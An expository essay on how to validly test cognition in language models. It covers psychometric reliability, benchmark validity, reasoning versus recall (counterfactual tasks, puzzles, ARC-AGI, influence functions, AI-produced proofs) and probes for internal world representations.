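A test has predictive validity if its scores predict behaviour outside the test. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 and another model could track what characters believed but had trouble working out what action should follow. Finally, evidence about response processes concerns how the test-taker arrives at the answer. Ullman's double space is a small piece of such evidence against GPT-3.5, because reasoning about beliefs shouldn't depend on spacing.

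A test also has to be reliable before it can be valid. If $r_{xx}$ is the correlation between a test's scores on two occasions, then its correlation with anything else, $r_{xy}$, has a ceiling:

$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}}$$

A test with a reliability of 0.40 can have a correlation of at most about 0.63 with another measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites work in which trivial format changes moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. In another experiment, relabelling two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A researcher can get almost perfect consistency by switching off the randomness and repeating one prompt, but this doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way if the prompt were reworded.

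Even a reliable questionnaire can mean something different in a model. People who call themselves talkative usually also call themselves outgoing, and psychologists infer a trait, extraversion, from many such patterns. The standard equation is

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is the list of one respondent's answers, $f$ is a shorter list of underlying factors, $L$ says how strongly each answer depends on each factor, and $e$ is error. Researchers estimate $L$ from the way answers vary together across respondents, so it depends on why the respondents differ. People differ in temperament, among other things. Models differ in size and training, and repeated runs of one model differ only by chance. There is no reason to expect the same $L$.

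In practice, psychological tests often don't measure the same thing in a language model as in a person. Lin describes models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Training that rewards agreeable answers can also lead a model to endorse every flattering item. Answers to the items then rise and fall together, so the five traits can't be told apart, even though the usual statistic for internal consistency looks excellent.

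Ability tests have the same problem. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to fit a well-established theory of human abilities to the benchmark scores of 591 models and couldn't get an acceptable match. They ended up with a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a single factor that combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

### Putting validity into numbers

Most benchmark designers haven't examined these problems closely. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 12% took all their items from readily available data, and another 27% took some of them from it. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only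 53% gave any evidence of construct validity. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are too large for that disagreement to explain.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) proposes measuring validity with the factor equation. Two mathematics benchmarks should both depend strongly on one factor, and a history quiz should depend on it less. But larger models do better at almost everything. On 19 reasoning tasks, an ordinary factor analysis attributed 72% of the variance it explained to a single factor, which partly tracked model size. Kearns added size to the equation as a cause of ability and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score. With these changes, the largest factor's share fell to 41%.

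A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term also gave 41%, so most of that result seems to come from the curve rather than from including size. The new factors also still correlated with size. The full method predicted scores on left-out tasks somewhat better than a rival method did, but the difference was not significant.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, would start earlier, with a theory of what the scores should look like. A nomological network is a stated set of relations between an ability, the tasks that belong to it, and other abilities. For reasoning, the network might include number sequences and syllogisms, and predict that reasoning scores correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers would build tests for each task, check that independently made tests of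 the same task agree, and then compare the correlations across many models with the network's predictions. If they don't match, researchers must change either the tests or the theory, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

This is a clear improvement on naming a benchmark "reasoning" and reporting the score. Researchers could still protect a favourite theory by blaming the tests, so any revision should be checked against new data. The starting theory also comes from human psychology, and Ilić and Gignac's result gives some reason to doubt that it applies to models. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may differ from the human one.

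Freiesleben rejects the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter view that a test is valid only if the ability exists in the test-taker and causes the score. This is hard to show for a language model, and a coherent set of scores may be enough to justify saying "reasoning" when predicting what a model will do. But cognition in the working sense means internal states that produce behaviour, so whether a model has it should be judged by Borsboom's standard, which correlations between scores can't meet alone.

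### Comparing models with people on many experiments

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments from 100 papers, because single experiments are easy to dispute. The topics include causal reasoning, moral judgement, physical reasoning and theory of mind. The CogGym system generates a web page for people and a prompt for models from one description of each experiment, so both get the same instructions and questions.

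Many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer, so Wu and colleagues measured how closely the models' answers resembled people's. They calculated the squared correlation, $R^2$, between the average human answer and the average model answer to each question. It is 1 if the two averages rise and fall exactly together. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video. When the researchers compared one half of the human participants with the other and corrected for the smaller groups, the figure was above 0.9 for all three.

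They tested some obvious explanations for the gap between the models and people. To see whether the original data were noisy, they had 521 new people repeat 15 of the experiments. The new answers matched the old ones with an average $R^2$ of 0.84, against 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Greater ability doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since people averaged 79% and Gemini 73% on the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, although 11 experiments are too few to rule it out for the rest. Gemini could name the source paper from the materials in 29 of 175 cases, but its recall of titles had no significant relation to how well it matched people.

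Gemini matched people almost perfectly on some experiments and hardly at all on others within the same topic, sometimes within the same paper. This is the most interesting result for construct validity, because the match should be steadier if all the experiments on a topic measured one ability in the model. The figures need careful interpretation, since they measure how closely the model resembles people. A model might reason well about beliefs and still disagree with people about blame. A close match wouldn't prove a shared mechanism either. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls that inference the "alignment as explanation" fallacy.

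### A test that both sides could accept

Critics of theory-of-mind claims want to rule out the possibility that models pass the tests by using shortcuts, and defenders want to rule out the possibility that models fail them for unfair reasons. A single behavioural experiment could help considerably with both.

The test would use sets of stories instead of single stories. In one version, John is away when the cat moves. In another, he watches through the window. In a third, the containers are glass and John looks at both before the question is asked, which removes the doubt about where he would look first. In the last, the question is about a photograph John took before he left. A model would get credit for a set only if it answered every version correctly, so a model that always named the first location would get no credit. Separate questions would check that the model knows where the cat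 is now and that people can see through glass.

A program could write thousands of these sets with new names, objects and wordings, and the researchers would keep them private until the experiment ended. People would answer the same questions with the same instructions and practice examples, and no time limit. The researchers would drop any story that people disagreed on and report how much each model's score varied with the wording.

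The same models would then play a game in which another player has out-of-date information and the best move depends on noticing it. Both sides would write down their predictions before anyone saw the results. If the stories measure theory of mind, story scores should predict game performance better than model size and a general reasoning score do. The test needs many separately trained models because a thousand runs of GPT-5 still count as one participant.

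Defenders would have to give up the claim for any model that passed the knowledge checks but kept failing the sets. They would also have to stop calling the stories a test of theory of mind if the scores did not predict play. Critics would have to accept that a model that did well on both has a general procedure for tracking what others know. If it did equally well on the photographs, that procedure might work for any out-of-date record, and researchers could only find out whether the model treats beliefs differently by examining its internal workings.

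## Are models reasoning or recalling their training text?

Psychologists write new false-belief stories because a model may have read the old ones, and the same concern applies to tests of arithmetic, logic and programming. A model may answer a question correctly because its training text contained that question, or a very similar one, with the answer, or because it worked the answer out by a procedure that would also work on other questions.

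If a model is recalling its training text, its accuracy should depend on how often similar items appeared in that text, and should fall sharply when a small change makes the familiar answer wrong. If it is reasoning, its accuracy should depend mainly on how many steps a problem takes, so a problem that nobody has written down before should be no harder than a famous one with the same number of steps.

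The most common case is probably somewhere between reasoning and recall. A model may have learned a general procedure from many worked examples, as a child learns long division by doing two hundred of them. The child works out the next answer rather than recalling it, but uses a method she didn't invent. Such a model should cope with new numbers and new combinations of familiar steps, and struggle when a problem needs a step it has never seen. This counts as cognition in the working sense used here because the procedure carries over to new cases, though it matters how far it does.

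### Contamination

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training text for long runs of words that also occur in the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. A better check is to write a new test of the same difficulty and see whether scores fall. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored only slightly lower. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave a high probability to the text of the old problems, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it.

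It's harder to say how much contamination inflated the theory-of-mind scores. Keller and Eisenmann point out that GPT-4 had probably read many of the published tests on which it matched people. When Chen and colleagues wrote new tests from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten points below people on every task. But the new tasks may simply have been harder.

Scores can also fall without contamination. In one standard task, a model has to determine whether one sentence follows from another, as "Some men are playing a sport" follows from a description of men playing soccer. Lappin reports that models do very well when the test pairs resemble their training examples and much worse when the pairs come from elsewhere, and takes this as a sign of pattern recognition. The models could equally be using a procedure that works over a limited range of inputs, so a test has to vary the novelty of its examples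 in a controlled way.

### Changing one rule

A counterfactual task keeps a familiar problem but changes one rule, so that the memorised answer is wrong. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, and its second column counts nines, so 7 + 2 gives 0 with 1 carried. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which again gives 0 with 1 carried. The method is the same in both bases, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. A model that has only memorised the base-ten sum will answer 89, which isn't a valid base-nine number because it contains the digit 9.

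In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues built eleven pairs of tasks on this plan. For example, they asked models to run code in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They added a comprehension check to each, such as asking which number comes next in an unusual number base, because a model that hasn't understood the new rule can't show whether it can apply it.

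GPT-4 and the other models did substantially worse on the changed versions, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the rule doesn't explain its lower scores. But most scores on the changed tasks were still above chance. Models also did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in nine and eleven. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the results as showing "narrow, context-specific procedures". That seems right for the models of 2023, because pure recall would have left them at or below chance in base nine and a fully general method would have worked about equally well in any base.

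People also make mistakes in base nine, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell made such a comparison in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave people and GPT models letter puzzles of the form "abc becomes abd, so what does ijk become?" When they shuffled the alphabet, people stayed accurate but the models got worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models were bad at counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people once it could write and run code. If so, the models could still see the analogy but failed at the counting needed to complete it.

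Current models do much better when they reason at length, as results on the altered false-belief stories showed, but they still sometimes follow the familiar plot instead of the altered one.

A newer experiment drops the familiar version altogether. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, invented a game with four buttons. One of them lights up red 90% of the time and the other three do so half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then says which one is biased. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds. The right way to combine the evidence is Bayes' rule. If $p_k$ is the current probability that button $k$ is the biased one, and $L_k$ is the probability of the latest colour if it is, then

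$$p_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_k L_k}{\sum_j p_j L_j}$$

Each button starts with a probability of 0.25. If you press A and see red, $L$ is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for the others, so A's probability rises to 0.225 / 0.6, or 0.375. Because the colours are random, a model can't recall a stored answer to a particular game. The researchers calculated that a perfect player would win 67.8% of the time.

People won about 61%, and so did the best models, such as GPT-5 mini. Several reasoning models drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people did. But every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press, even though the best policy is to press the most likely one available. The models couldn't have achieved these scores by recalling answers. They could have done so by learning a procedure well, since statistics textbooks teach Bayes' rule. Their weakness in gathering evidence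 suggests that they learned to apply the rule more thoroughly than to act on its results.

### Puzzles that get harder by degrees

Another approach is to keep the rules fixed and make the problem longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

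On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. One model could solve the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, which is perhaps the most telling result for the recall hypothesis. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of river-crossing puzzles in training.

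Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised two important objections. First, the models had to print every move, and long solutions exceeded their output limit. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of travellers can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The Apple group had marked models wrong for not solving these puzzles. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and several wrote one.

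The complaint about impossible puzzles is correct, but the one about length is only partly right. At ten tokens a move, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the Apple group allowed. The puzzle would exceed that limit at about 13 disks, and the models' accuracy had collapsed before then. The program also proves little, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and its solution is in many textbooks. Lawsen later described the reply as something of a joke, but people went on citing it.

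*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, partly supported both sides. Models still had trouble with the Hanoi puzzle at around eight disks, even when they could solve it a few moves at a time, which removes the length problem. But they could solve river-crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs when the puzzles had solutions. This removes most of the evidence that models found river crossing harder because it is less famous than Hanoi.

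Even the Hanoi result is ambiguous, because a model that follows a correct procedure but occasionally slips will also fail on long problems. If it gets each move right with probability 0.999, it will complete eight disks 77% of the time and ten disks 36% of the time. Both hypotheses therefore predict a steep decline with length. A test to separate them would compare a famous puzzle with a newly invented one that needs the same number of equally simple moves.

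The dispute is part of a large literature on reasoning failures. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts the reported failures by type of reasoning (intuitive, formal or physical) and by type of failure. Fundamental failures come from the architecture or training and appear across many tasks. Others are confined to one field of application. Robustness failures occur when a model does well on a task until someone makes a minor change to it. These bear most directly on recall. One example is weak inhibitory control, in which a model sticks to a learned pattern after the context has made it wrong, as when it gives the base-ten answer 89 to a problem in base nine.

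Some of the errors in the survey are weak evidence that models only recite, because people make them too. For example, models and people both reason worse about unfamiliar topics than familiar ones, and nobody concludes from this that people only recite.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to make recall useless by making every item new. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests.

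Sceptics often cited these tests, but models have now largely solved them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the annual competition, which the organisers released on 4 December.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | Competition winner, 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | Competition winner, 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, competition | Competition winner, 2026 | 72.56% |
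| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with an adapter | 100% |

A harness is the program that shows the model each screen and passes back its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) emphasizes this difference, and the 99.9% score does describe the model and the adapter together. But a person who forgot most of their thinking after every move would also play worse. Neither harness contains the rules of any game, so the extra 37 points can't have come from recalling them.

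How Astra played is more informative than its score. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't finding solutions by trying everything. ARC Prize reports that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that works similarly. The system tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves, and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

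Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the result as a vindication of symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the robustness of the ability the main open question. ARC-AGI can't answer this alone because, although each game is new, the format is familiar and developers can train on thousands of similar puzzles. Some of Frieder's own submissions used extra reinforcement learning. A high score therefore shows that a system can find and use rules it has never seen, within a style of problem it may have practised a great deal.

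### Which documents an answer depends on

All these experiments use a model's answers to infer what it took from its training text. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, can estimate which documents an answer depends on. They estimate how the answer would change if a document were deleted and the model trained again. Actually retraining the model to test each of millions of documents would take too much computation.

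The researcher starts with a trained model, a question with the model's answer, and one training document. The calculation returns a score for how much more or less probable the answer would become if the document had counted for slightly more in training:

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(d,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the model's weights, and $L(d,\theta)$ is the loss on document $d$, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, measures how the loss changes as each weight changes. The function $f(\theta)$ is the logarithm of the probability of the answer, and its gradient measures how each weight affects that. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss over the whole training text curves in each direction, and so how much a given change to the weights would raise that loss. Roughly, a document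 gets a high positive score if learning it would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely without raising the loss on the other documents much.

The formula is hard to compute because $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 49 billion billion entries. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation that treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the matrix with a product of much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights. In small models, the most influential documents tended to share words with the question, while in larger ones they more often shared its theme, sometimes in another language. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which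 it never quite does. Because it describes a small change around the finished model, it can miss a document that mattered early in training.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Laura Ruis and colleagues, 2024) used the method to compare reasoning with recall directly. It scored 5 million training documents for their influence on how two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

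With the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for more than half of the factual questions, but for very few of the mathematical ones. Each factual question had its own influential documents, whereas a document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence other slope problems with different numbers. The most influential documents for the slope problems often showed how to do the calculation, as a formula or as code.

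This is the best direct evidence for the middle case. The models seem to have learned from documents that explain or demonstrate how to find a slope, and then applied the method to new numbers. The evidence is limited because the questions were easy, and because 5 million documents are a small sample of the training text, so a page with the exact answer could lie outside the sample. But the sample did contain the answers to some of the mathematical questions, and the documents containing them weren't especially influential.

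Later work makes it harder to treat influential documents as the sources of a model's answers. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Language Model Pretraining*, Tyler Chang and colleagues (2024) searched the full 160-billion-token training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. Keyword search was better than influence scores at finding passages that stated a fact, but passages with high influence scores had more effect on the model's answer. Evidently, a document can help a model answer even a factual question without containing the answer. The absence of the answer from influential documents is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it first appears, and the overlap in influence between similar problems is the more convincing part of the finding by Ruis and colleagues.

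### What new theorems show

A model can't copy a proof that doesn't exist yet. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), a broader version of it. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This problem had been open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent of a matrix, which differs from the determinant only in having no minus signs, can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

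A long machine-checked proof isn't in itself evidence of originality. Claude has also produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, it follows a published exposition from 1995, so the achievement was one of translation. There was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis or VP ≠ VNP to translate, and those results rule out the idea that language models only reproduce stored text.

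They leave open how much of the method was already known. Mathematicians have analyzed an earlier AI proof, announced by OpenAI in October, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied in part on techniques Dunn had helped develop, though many had expected a proof to need new concepts. Other cases look similar. When ChatGPT solved a 60-year-old problem for an amateur, the mathematician Terence Tao said that everyone who had worked on it before had started with the same standard moves. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, ChatGPT instead used a formula that was well known in related fields but that nobody had thought to apply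 to the problem.

Mathematicians do much of their work by combining known ideas in ways that no expert had tried, so this hardly discredits the results. It does place them at the far end of the middle case, in which models learn general procedures from text and extend them very far. It is unclear whether the Riemann proof goes further. Romero reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

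Search is another unknown. In August, Claude improved a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, raising a lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, it first went through 650 ideas that didn't work, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself, and wrote 31 million tokens in all. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

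$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is over 99%. A proof checker can then pick out the attempt that worked. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman attributes a large part of the machines' advantage to this persistence, since they can keep going down unpromising paths "without getting overwhelmed". Blind search could never have found proofs of this size, so the attempts themselves must have been good. Still, we can't tell from the theorem alone whether the model usually reasons well or does so only occasionally, with a checker that rejects every failed attempt.

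It is also not always clear how much people contributed. Alpöge said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he contributed to the earlier work. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem appeared in September, hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about related work and his dealings with the company.

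OpenAI announced 377 results in October, but a list of successes doesn't show how often the models failed. To learn how general the ability is, researchers would have to choose a few hundred open problems in advance, fix the computing budget, and publish every attempt along with the human input. Mathematics also gives models unusually clear feedback, so success there may not extend to subjects where nothing checks the answer.

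De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people understanding, and that this one doesn't. That may be a fair complaint about what mathematicians have gained, but it has no bearing on whether the model reasoned, which depends on how it produced the proof. Finding out would partly require tracing the model's internal steps.

### A model that has never met the concept

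All this evidence is open to dispute because nobody knows exactly what text the big models were trained on. In the strongest proposed test, researchers would avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on text they can search in full, with one concept removed.

The concept could be number bases other than ten. The researchers would delete every document that uses or explains them, including web pages with hexadecimal colour codes. They would train one model on the remaining text, another on the complete text, and a third on text with the same amount removed at random, to control for any harm from the deletion itself. They would then give all three models the same short definition of base nine, a comprehension check, and sums such as 27 + 62, some with no worked examples and others with a few. The experiment would need several training runs and several concepts, since one concept might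 be unusually easy to reconstruct.

If the model trained without other bases did as well as the others when given only the definition, it would have to have learned carrying as a general procedure that works in base nine as well as base ten. Influence functions could then show where the procedure came from. The likely sources would be ordinary arithmetic and perhaps timetables, since adding minutes means carrying at sixty. The result would rule out recall of answers as the explanation for this ability, and the burden of proof would shift to anyone who still thought that larger models recite when they do the same thing.

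If it failed from the definition but caught up after a few examples, the middle case would be right, and the number of examples it needed would measure how far the procedure falls short of generality. If it kept failing while the model trained on the complete text succeeded, that would show that success at base nine depends on having read about such bases. This result would count against claims of general reasoning in models of that size, though a larger model might do better.

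In a harder version, the researchers would leave out the definition, set problems that are awkward to solve without the concept, and see whether the model came up with it. Success would be the clearest evidence that a model can form a concept its training text never contained, though failure would prove little, because most people wouldn't invent place value in base nine either.

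## Do models have internal representations of the things they talk about?

A model that works out an answer instead of recalling it has to represent the things the answer depends on. To work out where John will look for his cat, for example, it has to keep track of where the cat was when he left. Cognition in the working sense requires such internal representations, and researchers can look for them in a model's activations.

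### What has to be shown

A state represents something only if it carries information about it, the model uses that information, and the state can be wrong. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding used these conditions to define representation in language models, applying each one to a particular property, input and task. Suppose the input is "The dogs near the tree", the task is to continue it, and the property is having a plural subject. The activations must carry information about whether the subject is plural, and the model must use that information to choose between "is" and "are". The activations must also be able to indicate a singular subject by mistake, in which case the model should write "is".

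Error matters because without it we couldn't say what a state represents. If a state occurs in response to dogs and sometimes to foxes, it might represent dogs and sometimes misrepresent foxes as dogs, or it might represent dog-like animals and be correct every time. We can tell which only from how the model uses the state.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of Harding's scheme. It argues that tying a representation to one task makes it a less general explanation of what the model does. It also argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still work well within a narrow domain, as it did for navigators who steered by stars they believed circled the earth. Both objections seem largely right, so researchers should test a supposed representation on several tasks and shouldn't take good performance as proof that it is accurate.

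### Reading a property from activations

The usual way to look for information is to train a linear probe. The researcher runs the model on many inputs for which the property is known, and saves the activation $h$ at one layer and position each time. The probe is the formula

$$f(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. To compute $w \cdot h$, you multiply each number in $h$ by its weight and add up the results. If $h$ is (3, 1), $w$ is (1, −2) and $b$ is 0.5, then $f(h)$ is 1.5. For a yes-or-no property, a positive result can mean yes. An algorithm adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the results match the known answers, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs and repeats the process at other layers.

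Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, used probes like this after asking models how similar pairs of years were. Larger models tended to rate two years as more alike the further they were from about 2025, much as people distinguish large quantities less finely than small ones. In the Qwen family of models, the early layers carried information about the years as plain numbers, and their distance from 2025 became readable in the middle layers. But the researchers read the activations without changing them, so we can't tell from the probes whether the models used this information in their ratings.

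A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. They subtracted this score from the real one:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the property} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

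A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points. One that scores 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33 points, so it is better evidence that the model represents parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy.

Even a highly selective probe may find information that the model never uses. For example, a small network that judges whether film reviews are favourable might have one number in its activations that tracks the balance of praise and complaint, and another that tracks the length of the review. If the last layer multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0, changing the second number never changes the verdict. A probe could still read the length perfectly, and it would pass the random-label control because the activations do encode the length. To find out whether the network uses that information, a researcher has to change the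 number in the activations and check whether the verdict changes.

### Board games as small worlds

Board games suit this kind of experiment because the researcher knows the exact state of the board after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an eight-by-eight board, and a new tile turns over any opposing tiles that it traps in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues found an editable record of the board in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from randomly generated games. It was never given the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a non-linear probe could read the state of the board from the model's activations with high accuracy.

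Linear probes did badly, however, so it remained possible that the non-linear probes, which are more powerful, had computed the board themselves from some other record of the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, explained why the linear probes did badly. They were trained to classify squares as black, white or empty, but the network encoded each square relative to the player whose turn it was, as mine, yours or empty.

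Let $x$ be 1 for a tile that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's tile. Let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The tile's colour is then $x \times t$, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can't recover the colour because it can add $x$ and $t$ but can't multiply them. Once the researchers classified tiles by whether they belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, linear probes worked, and the researchers could control the network's moves by adding simple vectors to its activations. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong categories.

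*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on Othello, the models had learned similar features of the board, so the original result wasn't specific to one network.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of chess games between people. Linear probes could read the board from the model's activations, and Karvonen could edit the model's representation of it by changing those activations. The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill from their moves, which helps prediction because strong and weak players choose different moves. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations raised the model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

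This is good evidence that training on sequences alone can produce representations that meet Harding's conditions. The networks contain information about the board, they use it, and when their internal board is edited, they predict moves for a position that isn't the real one. But all these networks were trained on games with exact rules and few possible moves. A chat model that reads a story may or may not keep a comparable record of who is where.

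### Good predictions without the underlying law

Kepler could predict the paths of the planets from geometric patterns. Newton's laws explained those paths and also applied to problems that Kepler's patterns didn't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in neural networks. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

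They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems to a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different, nonsensical law for each sample, including one in which the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

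One objection is that a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so no network could work out the force from positions alone. The experiment allowed for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to vary within an orbit. In another version, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and the formula that fitted its predictions was still wrong.

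They also gave a smaller test to three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt gave 450 positions and 10 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. This is weaker evidence about language models because they may have encoded the law but failed to apply it to values that weren't identified as forces.

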